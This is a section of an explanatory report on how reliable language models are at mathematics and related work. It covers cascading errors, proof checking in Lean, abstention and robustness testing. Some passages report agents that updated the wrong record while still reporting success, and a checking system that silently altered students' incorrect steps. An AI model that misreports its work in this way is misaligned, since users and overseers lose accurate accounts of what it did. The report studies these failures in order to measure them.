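In many systems, each stage of work builds on the output of the previous one. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. Some beginnings contained a false calculation, such as 42 + 14 = 54, and others changed the unit partway, for example from minutes to seconds. Each test used 100 problems. The table shows percentage accuracy with the correct beginning and then with the altered one.

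| Model | False calculation | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |

GPT-4o mini used an incorrect value of 54 in its later steps and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash corrected a similar error and mentioned it in its answer. The results for changed units are less certain because many questions did not specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong. Missing steps, irrelevant remarks and false claims about what the problem's author believed had little effect on most models.

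By the same weighted average, if an earlier stage makes such an error in 5% of cases, GPT-4o mini's accuracy falls only from 98% to about 97%. The loss accumulates over many stages, as in the earlier pⁿ calculation. Real pipelines may also do worse than this test, because the models in the test could see the original question and the errors were easy to spot. A later stage that receives only the number 54 cannot check it.

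### Altered answers to medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

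Bedi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original by recognising the best treatment, but to answer the new version it must reject every alternative, including one that might be reasonable in practice. Question format also affected models of that period. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length…* that GPT-4o lost 25 points when the question type changed.

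The two reasoning models' scores fell the least, so newer systems may well do better on this test. However, the test supplies a list of possible answers and real patients do not, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unusual case in a clinic.

### Measuring agents' reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues developed 12 measures of reliability and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and the harm that failures cause. The models, run as agents, attempted each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times.

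For each task, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Over five runs, five successes score 1, and four successes and one failure score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Accuracy rose considerably over these two years, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Calibration improved, and newer models broke fewer rules. Consistency improved little, and on the assistant tasks the agents' confidence became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. The agents handled simulated tool failures well, but some still did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

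When accuracy is very high, consistency must also be high. If average accuracy is 99%, average consistency is at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)² = 0.96. A plateau in consistency therefore matters most on tasks where agents still fail fairly often.

Faulty benchmarks can also make models look unreliable. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier review found errors in 24 of them. Measured accuracy and calibration improved on the 26 sound tasks, because a model that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

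The reliability a user needs depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably. Some failures are hard to notice. In the business tasks that Li and colleagues studied, agents sometimes updated the wrong record and still reported success.

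### Does success in mathematics carry over to other work?

Mathematics scores may overstate a model's reliability in other fields. Mathematical answers are easy to check, so developers can run reinforcement learning on large sets of problems with known answers. This is much harder to do for legal advice or customer service. Models' stated confidence may also be unusually accurate in mathematics. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), nearly all of the 15 models had high accuracy and good calibration on mathematics, but five did worse on the whole test than a model that guessed at random and stated the correct odds of being right.

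GPT-6 Astra solved most of the research problems in First Proof's October batch, but it succeeded in only 58.3% of attempts at the business tasks, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4%. The standard errors are 2.0 and 1.6 points respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Greater mathematical ability did not make the model better at following a company's rules and updating its records.

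Some of this difference may come from training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks, and its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Tasks outside mathematics can therefore benefit from the same kind of training if a program can check the result.

Mathematical tests may also understate reliability in use. One wrong digit makes a mathematical answer worthless, but a summary with a clumsy sentence can still be useful. Many of the tests also use problems that researchers altered to expose weaknesses, and ordinary users would rarely send such problems. This argument is strongest for drafting and explanation, and it doesn't apply to refunds or insurance claims, where one wrong entry also spoils the result.

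Direct evidence on transfer is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models trained to reason about mathematics also improved in other fields, while others did not. This may be because transfer depends on shared methods. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. Training on the same method helped more than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons.

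All of those problems were mathematical, so applying the result to other work is a guess. If it also holds there, practice in checking every case of a proof should help a model find clashes in a timetable, but should help little with a medical question that depends on knowing a drug's side effects.

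## Which safeguards work when a problem is unfamiliar?

Running code prevents calculation errors, and a proof checker such as Lean rules out invalid proofs, but neither helps if the model has misread the problem. Automatic review of ordinary written proofs finds many errors but misses about a third of those in research-level work. A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, but its confidence is often too high on hard problems. Training mostly helps with the kinds of changes to problems that it covers. Developers can measure the remaining weakness by testing a model on new problem variants before release.

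### Running code

A model that writes a program only has to set up the calculation, because a computer carries it out. This prevents slips in arithmetic, which can otherwise accumulate over many steps. Code can also make up for a missing rule if there are few enough cases to list, as with the 243 colour patterns in the bead problem.

Writing programs helped older models considerably when numbers grew longer. Kutakh (2026) reports in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* that accuracy on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, fell by about 70% with a chain of thought but by only 14.3% with program-writing.

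Kutakh tested whether code also helps when names and numbers change but the numbers stay small. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals in three ways: with a chain of thought, by writing a single program, and by writing and running code one step at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the number of pairs in which the result changed.

| Method | Originals | Variants | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
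|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

The single program was the least robust method, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The 1,000 pairs are also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would be, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates and the same original appears in many pairs. At temperature zero, a model that misreads an original will usually misread it every time.

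In one problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. Each of the others sends two five-page letters a week, and Mike replies in kind, taking six minutes per page. He writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages, which takes three hours. The step-by-step method gave six hours all eight times, apparently because it counted the letters Mike received as well as those he wrote. Error messages can reveal faulty code, but a program that doubles the number of pages because the question was misread runs without an error, so running it does not alert the model to the mistake.

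Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested five models on problems presented as stories, as equations and as equations written out in words. For example, a story about a bus journey became the equation x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. Requiring models to write code did not consistently narrow the gap between a model's results on its best and worst presentations, and it widened the gap for Llama 3.3 70B. With code, some failures became formatting errors or program crashes, which are easier to notice than a wrong number. Without code, the models had to give only a final answer, so the study does not show how code compares with a chain of thought.

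### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An accepted proof therefore establishes the formal statement, however unfamiliar the problem is. This check prevents a common failure in First Proof, where long solutions skipped the hardest step.

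But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. In the alphabetical word-counting problem, a model might leave out the condition on the order of the letters and then prove that there are 130 words. Lean would accept the proof, although the answer to the user's question is 6.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about interpreting Lean-checked proofs, describes a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

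*Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists other typical mistakes, such as omitting a hypothesis or forgetting that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 = 0. Software specifications have similar faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an audit flagged possible bugs in 80 of 161 reference specifications for programs that models had to write and verify.

Even experts make mistakes when they formalise theorems. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalising 50 theorem statements by hand, and reviewed each one, for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. They also found seven papers whose published theorems were false as written, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing. The prompt encouraged the models to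 test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof, either of which could reveal a wrong statement.

Newer models translate ordinary statements far more reliably. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave 227 textbook statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well-formed, but two language models judged only 57.7% to be faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap came from real errors. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness test.

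GPT-5.2 rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review found only four real errors among them. Those four errors amount to about 1% of the statements the two models attempted. However, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and GPT-5.2 may have missed some errors.

Textbook statements also use standard definitions, while a new research problem may need definitions that Lean's main library lacks. Browning and colleagues rated the main results of 207 recent papers from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be to state, and gave 74 papers a 4 or a 5. A 5 means that writing the definitions would itself be a major research project. An AI system can write the missing definitions, but someone then has to check those too. According to Xena, the statement of one recently formalised theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600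 lines of definitions.

The formal statement may also cover less than the paper. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

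The kernel can also have bugs, though this is a much smaller risk. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, that Lean wrongly accepted. An outdated version of a second, independent checker also accepted it because of a different bug. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the Lean team fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Checking a proof with several up-to-date kernels makes such an error very unlikely, but it doesn't detect a theorem that was stated wrongly.

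### When the checked proof differs from the written one

Models often write a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. If the translation compiles, the theorem is correct, but the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct one, (x + 1)(x − 1)².

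Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the written proof is wrong.

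This happens because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof. If the original argument contains an error, the model has to depart from that argument to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical language is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that always succeeds, but doesn't establish how often translation fails in practice.

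The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, or a student who wants to know whether an argument works, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, where students most need an accurate check, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, it had silently fixed a small mistake, such as a missing transpose, because Lean would not accept the step otherwise.

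Translating a proof into a formal language in small pieces makes errors easier to find. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits a written proof into segments and follows its structure, so that a failed translation shows where the gap is. *FaithSieve* (2026) likewise uses Lean to check individual steps, because a strong prover might otherwise prove the whole claim without exposing a mistake in one step. This approach still requires a faithful translation of each step.

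### Checking proofs in ordinary language

When Lean lacks the necessary definitions, a language model can review the written proof directly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by having a model rewrite the proof as a series of short modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module depends on, and combines the error reports into a verdict.

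In one competition solution, an early result showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later step used this as proof that all its nonzero elements have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model caught the error when the premise and the conclusion were side by side.

The researchers also tested the method against referee reports from First Proof's second batch. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 errors in total. A single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports matched an error the referees had identified. When the same model reviewed the original proofs directly, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its reports matched. The difference in errors found is only about three, which is weak evidence by itself. The method also did better on competition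 solutions and on 100 research papers with known errors, which makes a real advantage more likely.

Repeating the check raised the share of errors found to only 71%. On the research papers, eight runs of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the known errors. A proof can therefore still be wrong when such a checker finds no errors in it. The First Proof test also included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one.

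### Declining to answer

If an answer can't be checked, a model can still avoid some errors by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It is at least 95% confident on 50 of them and gets 49 right. It is between 80% and 95% confident on another 30 and gets 25 right. It is less than 80% confident on the last 20 and gets 8 right.

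| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18 | 18% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 6 | 7.5% | 8 |
| 95% | 50% | 1 | 2% | 33 |

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c and declining is worth 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). If a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when p is above 80%.

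This calculation works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier calibration example, the model stated 90% confidence on unfamiliar problems but solved only 70% of them. All of those answers would pass the 80% threshold, and their average value would be 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. Developers therefore need to choose thresholds by grading answers to unfamiliar problems, because results on familiar ones would make the threshold look safer than it is.

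Some questions have no answer, so a model should decline them however capable it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly any better at declining. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. One possible reason is that models get no reward for declining when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers.

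*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to say that a problem had no solution. If models can already make this distinction, better prompts or training could help them report it without making them better at mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.1's result on BrokenMath fits this explanation, since an instruction to check the statement first prevented about half of its false proofs.

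Results from 2026 are mixed. Models missed many of the flaws in the ill-posed problems that Son and colleagues collected, but GPT-6.1 Sol produced no false proofs in the August test of refuted claims. Scoring rules can also encourage caution, as the negative scores in First Proof's third batch may have done.

### Training on varied problems, mistakes and variants

Training could remove the weakness rather than catch the errors it causes. Tong and colleagues found that training route-finding models on more varied questions helped them on new maps, but not on longer routes.

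Another approach is to train on the mistaken solutions that developers normally discard. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve mathematical problems, then fine-tuned other models on either its correct or its incorrect solutions. Qwen2.5-7B reached about 53.5% accuracy in mathematics with either set. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, however, it averaged 66.2% after training on incorrect solutions and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Tian and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions contain many valid steps and more varied reasoning, so the model is less likely to overfit to a few patterns.

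"Out of domain" here means a different subject, not an altered mathematical problem. The closest result for mathematics comes from the reverse experiment, in which models were trained on solutions to general-knowledge questions. The table shows their average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Model | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.4 | 38.4 |
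| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 14.0 |

The two larger models did not improve. Most of the gain for the two smaller Qwen models comes from one competition test, on which each scored ten points higher. Scores on that test rise in steps of 2.5 points, so each model probably solved only four more problems.

Training on variants would address altered problems more directly, but a model may learn only the template, as Llama 3.1 8B apparently did with the Alice problem. In the experiments on longer and combined problems, training also improved performance more reliably on new examples of the kinds of change it covered than on other kinds.

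### Testing new variants before release

Developers can estimate how much accuracy will fall by writing variants of problems from their own field. These should be new, since published variants may end up in training data. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces different variants on every run. Language models rewrite a problem's story but keep its numbers and calculation, so the original answer still applies. For example, a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading among them. Automatic checks then remove faulty or repetitive versions.

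GPT-5 lost 2.6 percentage points on rewritten GSM8K problems and only 0.1 on simple paraphrases. It scored 7.6 points below its GSM8K result on rewritten GSM-Symbolic problems, whose names and numbers had already been changed before the rewriting. All 14 models did significantly worse on the rewritten problems.

The filter probably makes these losses look larger. It discards many variants on which three older models all agree, because such variants may be too easy. Suppose a model solves 95% of the seed problems and 95% of 1,000 new variants, with 98% correct on the 800 easy variants and 83% on the 200 hard ones. Removing 600 of the easy variants would lower its score on the variants to 90.5%, so the filter alone would create a gap of 4.5 points. A developer who wants to estimate accuracy in use should remove faulty variants but keep the easy ones.

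If a variant keeps the original answer, a model that recalls that answer will get the variant right without solving it. Some variants should therefore have new answers, which a person or a separate program must verify. A person must also review variants that are meant to keep the original answer, as the faulty rewrite about first editions showed.

For a tutoring service, the seeds could be 300 real questions with verified answers. Staff would write one variant of each, covering the changes they expect from students, and run both versions with the same prompt and tools. If 24 pairs go from right to wrong and 9 go from wrong to right, the accuracy gap is (24 − 9)/300, or 5 percentage points. The earlier formula for paired problems gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 8.7 points. Separate results for new wording, larger problems and edits that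 change the solution method are more useful than one average, but each category needs enough pairs of its own.

The same test can show whether a safeguard is worth using. The service could run the variants with and without code, or at several confidence thresholds, and compare the errors that reach students. If it later trains the model on those variants, it will need new ones for the next test, including some with kinds of change the model wasn't trained on.
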